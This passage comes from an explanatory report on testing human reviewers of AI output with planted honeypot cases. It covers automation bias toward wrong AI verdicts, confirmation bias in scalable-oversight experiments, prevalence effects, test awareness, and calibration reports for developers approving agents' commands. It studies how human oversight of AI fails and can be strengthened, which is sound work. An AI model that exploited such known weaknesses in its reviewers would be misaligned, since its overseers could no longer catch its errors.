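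A breakdown can also show whether the average changed because the mix of people in the sample changed. The second study had more Western and fewer Chinese test takers, which would raise the average even if proctors behaved as before. Across all three groups, the rejection rate rose from 41% to 74%. With the first study's rates and the second study's mix of people, it would have been 47%, so the mix explains at most a small part of the improvement.

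It is unclear why the groups differ. Belzak and colleagues suggest a mismatch between proctors and test takers, since 70% of the proctors are from the Americas or Europe and 13% from Asia. The sessions may also have looked different on video, for example if some groups look away from the screen more often while composing. Reviewing comparable sessions from each group both with and without a fake alert would help separate these explanations. An organisation that plans to break its results down by group should plant enough cases in every group from the start, because 15 or 20 per group can reveal only very large differences.

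### How proctors could score above 90% and still defer

In the conference talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, Lee (2026), one of the three researchers, said the proctors consistently scored above 90% on their "accuracy calibration metrics". Lee doesn't explain how Duolingo calculates these metrics, but proctors could score that high and still accept half of all false alerts.

If 5% of the alerts in routine work are false, a proctor who upholds every correct alert and half of the false ones is right 97.5% of the time (95% + 2.5%). A proctor who upholds every alert without watching the video is right 95% of the time. The first proctor's accuracy stays above 90% as long as fewer than one alert in five is false. In routine cases the AI's verdict seldom conflicts with the evidence, so these cases seldom show whether a proctor is checking the evidence or going along with the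 AI.

Another weakness of scores based on agreement is that they can't reveal an error everyone shares, though they are useful for finding proctors with odd standards. Duolingo says on its blog that it monitors how much proctors' decisions vary and retrains those who are out of line with the rest. It credits AI tools with making decisions more consistent, citing as an example that about 90% of proctors agreed with its plagiarism detector when it identified plagiarism. That is a good result if the detector is nearly always right, but proctors who defer to the same false alert also agree with each other, and the one colleague who rejects it looks like the outlier.

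The remedy is to plant cases where the AI is wrong and report accuracy on them separately.

Lee also cites a study from the Wharton business school in which people answered reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Compared with people working alone, their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed it about 80% of the time. These figures imply that using the assistant raises average accuracy if it is right more than about 38% of the time, so deferring to it can be sensible for someone who just wants correct answers. Deferring is much less sensible for a reviewer, whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

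### How strong the effect is elsewhere

Much of the other evidence comes from medicine. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These differences overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions also improved accuracy.

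A randomised trial in Pakistan is also limited by having no group that worked without AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases. Half received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points, even though consulting ChatGPT was optional. Only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

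Other studies find much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image before seeing an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among those where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. The AI corrected an expert's error only 29 times, so following it against their first judgement did the experts slightly more harm than good.

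*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and no such bias in four others. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no reason to check carefully. This is a fair criticism of many experiments, but it can't explain the Duolingo result, where trained proctors believed they were doing their real job. The evidence that people defer to wrong verdicts is strong, but the rate varies too much between tasks for one workplace's figure to be applied to another.

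Changing what reviewers see can reduce deference. In a later randomised trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, one group was told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic light on each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

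### Growing more confident in wrong answers

Duolingo told its proctors to look for evidence, and this seems to have helped. But looking for evidence can also leave people more convinced of something false. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this as a problem for scalable oversight, the field that studies how people can check AI systems more capable than themselves.

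They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions, each with two possible answers, over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, the participants:

1. gave a first estimate of how likely each answer was to be correct;
2. read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate;
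3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 answered 36 questions correctly and 12 incorrectly. When it was wrong, participants' average confidence in its answer rose when they read it, and rose again after they did their own research. They moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so the research had some value. But if it had been exposing GPT-4's errors, confidence in the wrong answers should have fallen.

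Half of the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it, and experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version, reports that a second wave of participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer on top of $17.50 per question, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

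Participants' explanations suggest how this happened. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Duolingo's revised guidelines reverse this reasoning by requiring a proctor who finds nothing to reject the alert. A reviewer who wants to avoid the participants' mistake should decide before searching how to treat a search that finds nothing.

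Recchia and colleagues call the effect confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. The experiment can't fully establish this, because both randomised groups saw GPT-4's answer. The questions were also far outside most participants' knowledge, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the effect may be weaker with expert judges or easier material.

The closest thing to a baseline is a separate group of ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They got 73% right, about the same as everyone else, but their scores were far more spread out. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and they weren't randomly assigned.

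A reviewer who defers to GPT-4 can be as accurate as one who judges independently, but less useful. Someone who always adopts GPT-4's answer scores 75% on these questions and catches none of its 12 errors. Someone who scores 73% independently, with mistakes unrelated to GPT-4's, would correctly dispute about nine of those errors and wrongly dispute about ten of its 36 correct answers. An organisation would need some way to settle these disagreements, but it would at least know which answers to recheck.

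An earlier experiment by the same team hints at another way to encourage disagreement. 192 people each chatted freely with GPT-3.5 about four questions, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Those who read both sides did better on questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong. But this finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy.

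## How rare errors and knowledge of the tests change reviewers' behaviour

Adding honeypot cases to a queue exposes reviewers to more faults, and reviewers who know about the tests may also work differently. Both changes can improve review, but they also mean that the measured miss rate may not hold for a queue without honeypots.

### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this *prevalence effect* in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using a task that resembled baggage screening. Participants looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

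In another of their experiments, which mixed common and rare targets, participants missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of images, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%. More than half of all images contained a target, so finding targets often did not stop participants from missing the rare ones. Likewise, a developer who often rejects commands for using the wrong file name may be no better prepared to notice the rare command that leaks a password.

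Detection can be much worse for even rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. People playing a game have little reason to be thorough, so the exact figures may not apply to professionals.

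*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) did, however, find the effect in professionals who had just finished training. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth, where the screeners detected them better, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. The screeners also received feedback during the fourth set, which may have helped as much as the extra threats did.

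The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes what was in effect a honeypot study. Over nine months, researchers inserted 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, their miss rate was less than half that. But that session took place outside normal clinical work, so the higher prevalence of cancer may not explain the whole difference. A large laboratory study from 2003 found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately radiologists detected disease.

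### Why people miss rare faults

One explanation is that people stop searching too early because "nothing there" has nearly always been the right answer. Another is that they search as thoroughly as before but need stronger evidence to decide that they have found something.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that when targets become rarer, people look at fewer objects and decide faster that nothing is there, which points to early stopping. They also raise fewer false alarms, which points to a higher threshold. However, someone who looks at fewer objects has fewer chances to mistake a harmless one for a threat, so early stopping could also explain the drop in false alarms.

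A laboratory test in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* supports the view that screeners change their threshold for reporting a threat when threats are rarer. Its 71 professional screeners had lower hit and false alarm rates when one bag in eight contained a threat than when half did. They also worked faster when threats were rarer, yet they scored higher on d′, the standard measure of how well someone tells dangerous bags from harmless ones. The thesis considers a real improvement implausible and attributes the difference to a changed threshold.

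Some misses are slips. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, 20 young adults searched for tools, and half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows how many targets each group missed.

| Prevalence | No correction possible | Correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 10% | 4% |
| **10%** | 19% | 10% |
| **2%** | 31% | 10% |

Many participants had evidently seen the tool but pressed the usual key out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe responded in 2009 by testing a more difficult search, and people still often missed some types of rare target even though they could correct themselves. Such slips therefore probably account for a large share of misses in quick, easy tasks and a smaller share in difficult ones.

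The explanations call for different remedies. A developer who approves a command by reflex would benefit from a few seconds to undo the approval. If the honeypot software waits that long before revealing a test, the organisation can also count how many misses were slips. Someone who stops reading halfway through a long command needs a shorter or clearer prompt. A developer who reads everything but hesitates to reject needs a clearer standard for rejection.

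It is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to people who seldom learn whether they were right, as is usual for people who approve commands. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, lowered the prevalence of targets from 80% to 20%. This made participants who received feedback after each answer miss more targets. Those without feedback did not reliably miss more, but they raised more false alarms, perhaps because they suspected they were overlooking something. Fleck and Mitroff also gave no feedback and still found the usual effect, but their targets were much rarer and they told participants so in advance.

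### How honeypots change the miss rate

If people miss faults because faults are rare, planting more of them should help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, but the bursts also increased false alarms.

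Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets through the task instead, much closer to how honeypots work. In their first experiment, students searched 250 displays for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. The researchers then added 50 displays that all contained a T and showed the students where it was after each answer. Students became better at finding the original Ts, with no significant change in false alarms. The added displays were a large increase in targets, raising the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%.

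In the second experiment, students looked for both T and O. When every planted target was the same letter, detection of that letter improved but detection of the other did not. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often. They didn't inspect more items overall. Honeypots that are mostly file deletions might therefore make reviewers better at noticing deletions but not leaked passwords. Becker and colleagues leave open whether a varied set of weapons would help people find weapons in general.

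Honeypots may also be no better than other safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each case. The inserted cases may still have had an effect, because the study compared them with another safeguard.

Suppose 0.1% of the real cases in a queue are faulty, and an organisation adds honeypots at a seeding rate of 3%, all of them faulty. Of every 10,000 cases, 300 are now honeypots and 9,700 are real, and about 10 of the real ones are faulty. The prevalence that the reviewer experiences is

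0.03 + 0.97 × 0.001 = 3.1%

This is 31 times the real figure, and about 97% of the faults the reviewer meets are planted. If half of the honeypots were sound, about 1.6% of the cases the reviewer sees would be faulty.

The 2005 experiment gives a rough idea of how this could change the miss rate. Misses rose by 14 percentage points, to 30%, when prevalence fell from 10% to 1%, and the estimate here assumes the same rise for every tenfold fall. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the study behind the screening game figures, supports a curve of this general shape, because it found a logarithmic relationship between how often an item appeared and how often players detected it. The reviewer would miss 30% + 14% = 44% of faults at 0.1% prevalence, and 30% − 14% × log₁₀(3.1), or about 23%, at 3.1%.

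| | Miss rate on honeypots | Miss rate on real faults |
|---|---|---|
| **No honeypots** | Not measured | 44% |
| **3% seeding, real faults resemble the honeypots** | 23% | 23% |
| **3% seeding, real faults do not resemble them** | 23% | 44% |

The organisation measures a 23% miss rate whether or not the real faults resemble the honeypots. If they do, the figure is correct while the honeypots stay in the queue, and the honeypots prevent about two misses for every ten real faults. If they don't, the reviewer's miss rate on real faults is nearly double the measured rate. An organisation that tests for a month and then stops cannot rely on the 23% in either case. These numbers come from people looking for tools in artificial images, so a workplace could see a much smaller effect or none.

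### Time at the task

The European Union allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, after which they take a ten-minute break or move to another position. According to the Basel thesis on X-ray screening, the limit probably comes from vigilance research, in which people watch for rare signals and often get worse at spotting them after 15 to 20 minutes. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments are brief, while a screening image stays visible until the person moves on. An approval prompt also stays visible, so a reviewer whose attention lapses briefly may still catch the error.

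In the laboratory test with 71 screeners, one group worked for 60 minutes without stopping and the other took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, although the group without breaks reported more distress. The screeners' threshold for raising an alarm did change early in the session. The researchers had told them how common threats would be, but they adjusted fully only after about 20 minutes of experience. After that, they raised fewer false alarms when threats were rarer and more when half of the bags contained a threat.

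The thesis also reports a four-month field study at an airport, where 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time. They inspected about 250,000 images, more than 6,000 of which contained projected threats. Their hit rate fell over the session only when they inspected many images per minute. The thesis prints the coefficient for this result with a positive sign, which would imply the opposite, but the sign is probably a misprint. An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern, with a drop of two percentage points when screeners handled more than 5.4 images per minute. Screeners in the four-month study could stop when they felt tired and worked for about 35 minutes on average, so the results may understate how much the hit rate would fall over a compulsory hour.

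The speed of work may therefore matter more than the time spent on it. This may partly explain why Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

Honeypots should appear throughout a session, and the system should record how long the reviewer has been working and how many cases per minute they have recently decided. If all honeypots come in the first 15 minutes, the organisation measures reviewers before they have adjusted to how rare faults are. Giving each case the same chance of being a honeypot works better than planting one every half hour, because busy periods then get more honeypots, just as they get more real faults.

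To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% early in a session to 30% late in it, an organisation needs about 290 faulty honeypots from each part of the session. A team can review that many in a reasonable time, but one reviewer usually can't.

### What reviewers know about the tests

The same honeypot measures different things depending on whether reviewers are unaware of the tests, know about them but cannot tell which cases are tests, or can recognise the test cases.

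If reviewers don't know that tests exist, their scores come closest to showing how they normally work. Duolingo's proctors didn't know about the tests when they received the fake cheating alerts. Secrecy is hard to maintain because a single message revealing a test ends it, so this approach suits a one-off study better than a permanent programme. The planted faults also raise the prevalence of faults, even if nobody suspects them.

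Reviewers who know about the tests but can't identify them have to treat every case as a possible test, so any extra care they take also benefits real cases. Their scores measure how well people work while being tested, which is the relevant figure for an organisation that intends to keep testing. The scores probably overstate how well untested colleagues work.

A reviewer who recognises honeypots can be careful with those and careless with everything else. The score then shows what the reviewer can do when they know someone is checking. Even partial recognition distorts it. If a reviewer recognises a share r of the faulty honeypots and always rejects those, then

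measured miss rate = (1 − r) × miss rate on unrecognised honeypots

Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of the honeypots they don't recognise and none of those they do. If they recognise 6%, the share that Houston's forensic analysts reported discovering, the measured miss rate is 37.6%, and the distortion hardly matters. If they recognise half, the measured rate falls to 20%.

A full comparison would require randomly assigning reviewers to the three conditions, giving them the same honeypots, and checking their real decisions as well. Several experiments cover part of this. In the 1977 study, for instance, forensic laboratories made fewer errors on declared test samples than on disguised ones.

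In the fourth experiment by Becker and colleagues, 81 students searched for two letters, one of which made up 80% of the planted targets. Some students learned after each answer that the target had been planted, while the others couldn't tell planted displays from the rest. Both groups got better at finding the frequently planted letter, improving on average from 70.5% to 78.9%. People therefore don't need to know about planted cases to benefit from them. Only the students with feedback improved on the other letter, and the evidence for that improvement is weak (p = .042). Because the feedback came after the answer, neither group could treat planted displays differently, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people recognise tests in advance.

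Becker and colleagues also cite an experiment by Miyazaki in which video-recording people as they searched improved their detection overall but did not reduce the prevalence effect. Encountering targets more often and knowing that someone is watching may therefore improve performance in separate ways.

### Checking whether the measurement disturbs the work

An organisation can find out whether honeypots change its own reviewers' behaviour by varying the seeding rate. It might randomly assign each reviewer to weeks in which 1% or 10% of cases are faulty honeypots. If the curve from the worked example applied, reviewers would miss about 29% of the honeypots in the 1% weeks and 16% in the 10% weeks. Detecting that difference would take about 160 honeypots at each rate, or about 16,000 cases at 1% and 1,600 at 10%.

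The types of fault should stay the same at both seeding rates, and no reviewer should see the same honeypot twice, or familiarity could explain any improvement. Changing the seeding rate weekly instead of hourly gives reviewers time to adjust. If the miss rate falls as seeding rises, the organisation knows that its usual measured miss rate understates the miss rate in a queue without honeypots. It should also compare approval rates on real cases, which the log already contains. A lower approval rate in the 10% weeks would suggest that reviewers had also become stricter with real commands.

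Honeypot scores alone can't show whether reviewers catch more real faults. To measure that, experts have to re-examine a random sample of real decisions without knowing what the reviewer decided. This takes a lot of expert time when faults are very rare. With a prevalence of 0.1% and a miss rate of 44%, experts would need to check about 23,000 approved cases to find ten missed faults. They can reduce this number by sampling risky types of command more heavily and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

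Rejected cases take much less work to audit. If reviewers reject 2% of 10,000 real cases, experts can re-examine all 200 and see whether false rejections have increased since the honeypots began. An increase would be a drawback of the programme, and Wolfe's group saw this side effect when they tried bursts of frequent targets.

Decision times can help show whether reviewers recognise the tests. The fairest comparison is between sound honeypots and real commands of similar length that the reviewer approved. If the honeypots consistently take longer, reviewers may have noticed something odd about them. Similar times are reassuring, but a reviewer can recognise a test without slowing down.

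Honeypots that contain a fault are less suitable for this comparison because a reviewer can stop reading once they find it. In the fourth experiment by Becker and colleagues, students took about 1.9 seconds to find a target and 2.8 seconds to decide correctly that there was none.

Decision times for neighbouring cases are also useful. Fleck and Mitroff's participants responded 231 milliseconds faster leading up to a miss than leading up to a hit. After missing a rare target, they were 161 milliseconds slower than just before it, although nobody had told them about the error. A similar slowdown after a missed honeypot, before any message appears, would suggest that the reviewer noticed the mistake too late. If reviewers slow down only after the message and return to their usual speed within a few cases, the feedback is briefly changing how they treat real work. The organisation can exclude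 those cases when it measures normal decision times, or delay the feedback until the end of the session.

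## How reviewers can use their own accuracy data

A developer who learns that they missed 8 of 20 faulty honeypots knows they approve too many faulty commands, but not which commands to check more carefully. They can learn this from a private report if it includes more than a score.

### What a useful report contains

Suppose the developer has answered 40 honeypots over three months, half of them faulty and half sound. The first page of their report might contain this table, with 95% intervals calculated by the Wilson method described earlier:

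| | Honeypots | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All faulty commands (misses)** | 20 | 8 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| **Faulty: deletes or overwrites files** | 10 | 2 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| **Faulty: sends data to an outside server** | 10 | 6 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| **Sound commands (false rejections)** | 20 | 2 | 10% | 3% to 30% |

The breakdown by type is probably the most useful part of the table, but also the least certain. If the developer were equally good at both types, a difference this large would still arise by chance about one time in six. The developer should treat the difference as a reason to reread the six commands they missed. If all six bury the destination address in a long list of options, that pattern is better evidence of a weakness than the percentage, and it gives the developer something specific to look for.

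The report should therefore include every missed case, with the original prompt, the developer's decision and an explanation of the fault. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* describes a training exercise in which software shows readers their own marks on the images alongside the true locations of the cancers. The equivalent for a developer would be to see the reason they gave at the time next to the planted fault. Gale's *PERFORMS* divides radiologists' errors into failing to search the right area, failing to detect the abnormality, and detecting it but not acting on it. A developer who never read the destination address needs a different habit from one who read it and thought it harmless.

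The report should also include results from earlier periods, although small changes mean little. A fall from 8 misses in 20 cases to 5 in the next 20 could easily be luck, so a monthly chart would mostly show noise. A running total over a year, from cases of similar difficulty, is more informative.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

The report can also compare how sure the developer was with how often they were right. For this, the developer has to give a probability with every decision, whether the command is real or a honeypot.

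Suppose the developer reported being 95% sure on each of the 40 honeypots and got 30 right, or 75%. Their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 20 percentage points. The interval for 30 out of 40 runs from about 60% to 86%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck.

The Brier score combines confidence and accuracy in one number:

Brier score = average of (stated probability of being right − outcome)²

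The outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. Each correct decision at 95% adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The developer's score is

(30 × 0.0025 + 10 × 0.9025) / 40 = 0.2275

Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the developer did with near-certain answers. If the developer had said 75% every time, they would have scored 0.1875. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap.

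The table adds a reviewer who is also right on 30 of 40 but is more confident about some cases than others.

| Stated confidence | Correct decisions | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95% on all 40** | 30 | 20 points | 0.2275 |
| **75% on all 40** | 30 | None | 0.1875 |
| **95% on 20, 55% on the other 20** | 19 and 11 | None | 0.1475 |

All three make ten errors. Better calibration alone does not help reviewers catch more faults, because a developer who learns to report 75% confidence instead of 95% but makes the same decisions will approve the same eight bad commands.

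The reviewer with two levels of confidence is in a better position, because nine of their ten errors are among the 20 cases they felt unsure about. If a colleague who gets 75% of those cases right decides them instead, the total falls from ten errors to six. A reviewer who says 75% every time can't tell which cases to hand over, and giving the same colleague 20 random cases would leave about ten errors. In practice, handing over the unsure cases would probably prevent fewer than four errors, since cases that puzzle one reviewer tend to puzzle others.

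### When honeypots exaggerate overconfidence

The 20-point gap can be misleading if honeypots are faulty much more often than real commands. The developer can't tell which commands are planted, so their stated confidence may suit their ordinary work.

Suppose only 1% of real commands are faulty, and the developer errs at the same rates as on the honeypots, missing 40% of faulty commands and wrongly rejecting 10% of good ones. They would be right on 0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 90%, of real commands. Their confidence of 95% would be only about five points too high.

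This average also combines very different accuracy rates for approvals and rejections. Because sound commands are so common, about 99.6% of the developer's approvals would be correct, but only about 6% of their rejections would be, so the developer is slightly underconfident when approving and very overconfident when rejecting.

An organisation that knows roughly how common real faults are can reweight the honeypot results in this way. Otherwise, it could instead ask the developer how likely they would have been to notice if this command were dangerous. The developer can compare their answer with their 60% detection rate on faulty honeypots. That rate doesn't depend on the proportion of honeypots that were faulty, unless the proportion itself changes how the developer reviews commands.

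### What a reviewer can change

Lower confidence catches more faults if it changes a decision. Let q be the chance that a command is faulty, L the loss if a faulty command runs, and C the cost of rejecting a sound one. Rejecting is the better choice when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × C, which means when

q > C / (C + L)

If a false rejection costs $5, the threshold is about 9% for a command that could destroy $50 of work and about 1% for one that could destroy $500. A developer who thinks each command has a 5% chance of being faulty should approve the first and reject the second. If 25% of the commands they give a 5% chance are actually faulty, they should reject both.

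It takes both error rates to tell whether a reviewer needs a different threshold or better skills. The NHS guidance *Breast screening* applies this idea to people who read mammograms in England. It compares each reader's results from real work with the national averages for cancers detected and women recalled for further tests.

| Cancers detected | Women recalled | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|
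| **Above average** | Below average | Nothing |
| **Above average** | Above average | Review the unnecessary recalls |
| **Below average** | Below average | Review the missed cancers and consider recalling more women |
| **Below average** | Above average | Review both kinds of error, consider sitting in with stronger readers, and agree a training plan |

The developer in the example can make the same comparison. If their colleagues miss 20% of faulty commands and wrongly reject 25% of sound ones, the developer is probably just more lenient and could reject more readily. If the colleagues miss 20% but wrongly reject only 5%, they are better at telling faulty commands from sound ones, and the developer needs to learn what those colleagues are looking at. An average is only a reference point, though, because a whole team can be too lenient, and even an excellent team will have someone below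 its average.

Slowing down may not be enough to help a developer who does poorly on one type of case. When Wolfe's group tested ways to improve detection of rare targets, forcing people to respond more slowly was one of the remedies that failed. Extra time is more likely to help if the developer spends it on a specific check, such as finding the destination address in every command that sends data.

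Another option is a second opinion, which the NHS programme requires for every mammogram. When two readers disagree, a third reader or a panel decides. *Breast screening* notes that this arbitration can reduce unnecessary recalls but can't find more cancers, since it doesn't normally cover cases that both readers passed. For the same reason, a developer who wants to catch more faults should get a second opinion on commands they are inclined to approve, because having a colleague check only the doubtful rejections can only make the review more lenient.

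Asking for a second opinion without revealing one's own view may also help. The guidance cites evidence that when the second reader can't see the first reader's decision, the pair detects more cancers but also recalls more women who don't have cancer.

Finally, a reviewer can decline cases beyond their skill. If the developer misses 60% of commands that leak data and a colleague misses 20%, the colleague should review those commands whenever possible. This works only if the organisation gives reviewers somewhere to send such cases and doesn't treat every referral as a failure.

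### Overconfidence in a fact-checking experiment

Reviewers who see an AI's prediction also have to decide how much weight to give it. They may give it too little because they distrust the AI or because they trust their own judgement too much. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tried to separate these explanations with an online fact-checking experiment. The paper's August 2026 version reports two stages of the experiment.

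In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They knew that about 65% of the statements in the database were true. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. They could also search the internet. Participants then gave their own probability. They earned 35 cents for each statement they classified correctly, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities.

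Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as if they had always followed GPT-4o (73.3%). When GPT-4o's probability estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they added useful knowledge. But when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

The probabilities participants gave were too extreme. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as definitely true, 16% were false. Errors in the database may explain part of this. When the researchers checked 50 statements, they disagreed with the recorded answer on three and found too little information to judge another three. But errors at that rate could not explain the whole 29%.

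In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants judged some statements with GPT-4o's estimates and others without them. The researchers used the judgements made without AI to estimate how much people's own information was worth. This let them estimate how much weight people gave that information when they also saw GPT-4o's estimate. In a simple version of their model, a weight of 1 is correct if the two sources of information are independent. Participants gave their own information a weight of 1.6 and GPT-4o's estimate a weight of 0.8.

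These weights apply to the logarithm of the odds. If a participant finds evidence that should double the odds that a statement is true, a weight of 1.6 means the participant roughly triples them (2^1.6 = 3.0). If GPT-4o's estimate should double the odds, a weight of 0.8 means the participant multiplies them by about 1.7 (2^0.8).

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting participants' overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of GPT-4o's estimate would raise it by only 0.1. An ideal reasoner with the same information would gain 2.2 points. The researchers estimated these gains with a model and did not train anyone to be less overconfident. They also assumed that all participants combine information in the same way, and the analysis was not in their preregistered plan.

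An earlier study by Agarwal and others found the opposite pattern in professional radiologists, who gave their own judgement a weight of 0.87 and the AI's prediction a weight of only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is a hypothesis based on two different tasks, but the contrasting results mean that a developer can't assume which error they make, and would have to compare their decisions on similar honeypots with and without an AI verdict.

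Overconfident reviewers of an AI's work should look for evidence that doesn't come from the AI rather than simply defer to it more often. In the experiment, overconfidence was especially strong among participants who reported not using outside sources.

The second stage also supports dividing cases between people and the model. Accuracy was 72.3% when people decided every statement with GPT-4o's estimate in front of them. It was 74.9% when GPT-4o decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest with its estimates shown. Without those estimates it was still 74.7%, so most of the improvement came from dividing up the cases.

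This division has to change as AI improves. For a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, Agarwal and colleagues predict that the best policy would still give people about 14% of the statements, but that this would raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. Reviewers' accuracy data can show where they are still better than the AI and where they no longer are.

### Whether feedback improves performance

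The participants in this experiment saw the correct answer after every statement and had practised on five others beforehand, but they were still badly overconfident. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so we can't tell how much the feedback helped. A reviewer can dismiss a single wrong answer as bad luck more easily than a report showing that they were wrong on 29% of the cases they felt certain about.

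Research on calibration training gives some support for showing reviewers such summaries. In 1980 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people intensive feedback on how well their stated probabilities matched their accuracy. Calibration improved, mostly after the first round of feedback, but the improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. A developer who becomes well calibrated on trivia questions may therefore still be overconfident about shell commands.

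Feedback on performance has a more mixed record. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi's 1996 review of experiments found that feedback improved performance on average but sometimes lowered it. They argued that feedback becomes less effective as it shifts attention from the task to the person. Cochrane reviews of audit and feedback, in which health professionals receive a summary of their own practice, have generally found small improvements that vary widely between studies. These findings are a reason to begin a report with the missed commands and what was wrong with them, rather than with the developer's rank in the team.

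Cox's experiment suggests that accurate feedback can even make rare faults harder to catch. A developer who hears "correct, no fault" hundreds of times may learn mainly that faults are rare. Telling reviewers about their errors on planted faults mostly avoids this problem, because it doesn't confirm every routine approval.

The experiments with planted targets don't settle whether feedback should come immediately or later. An immediate message reaches developers while they still remember why they approved the command, but a periodic summary can reveal patterns that no single message could. Most organisations would probably do well to use both.

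### The PERFORMS scheme in breast screening

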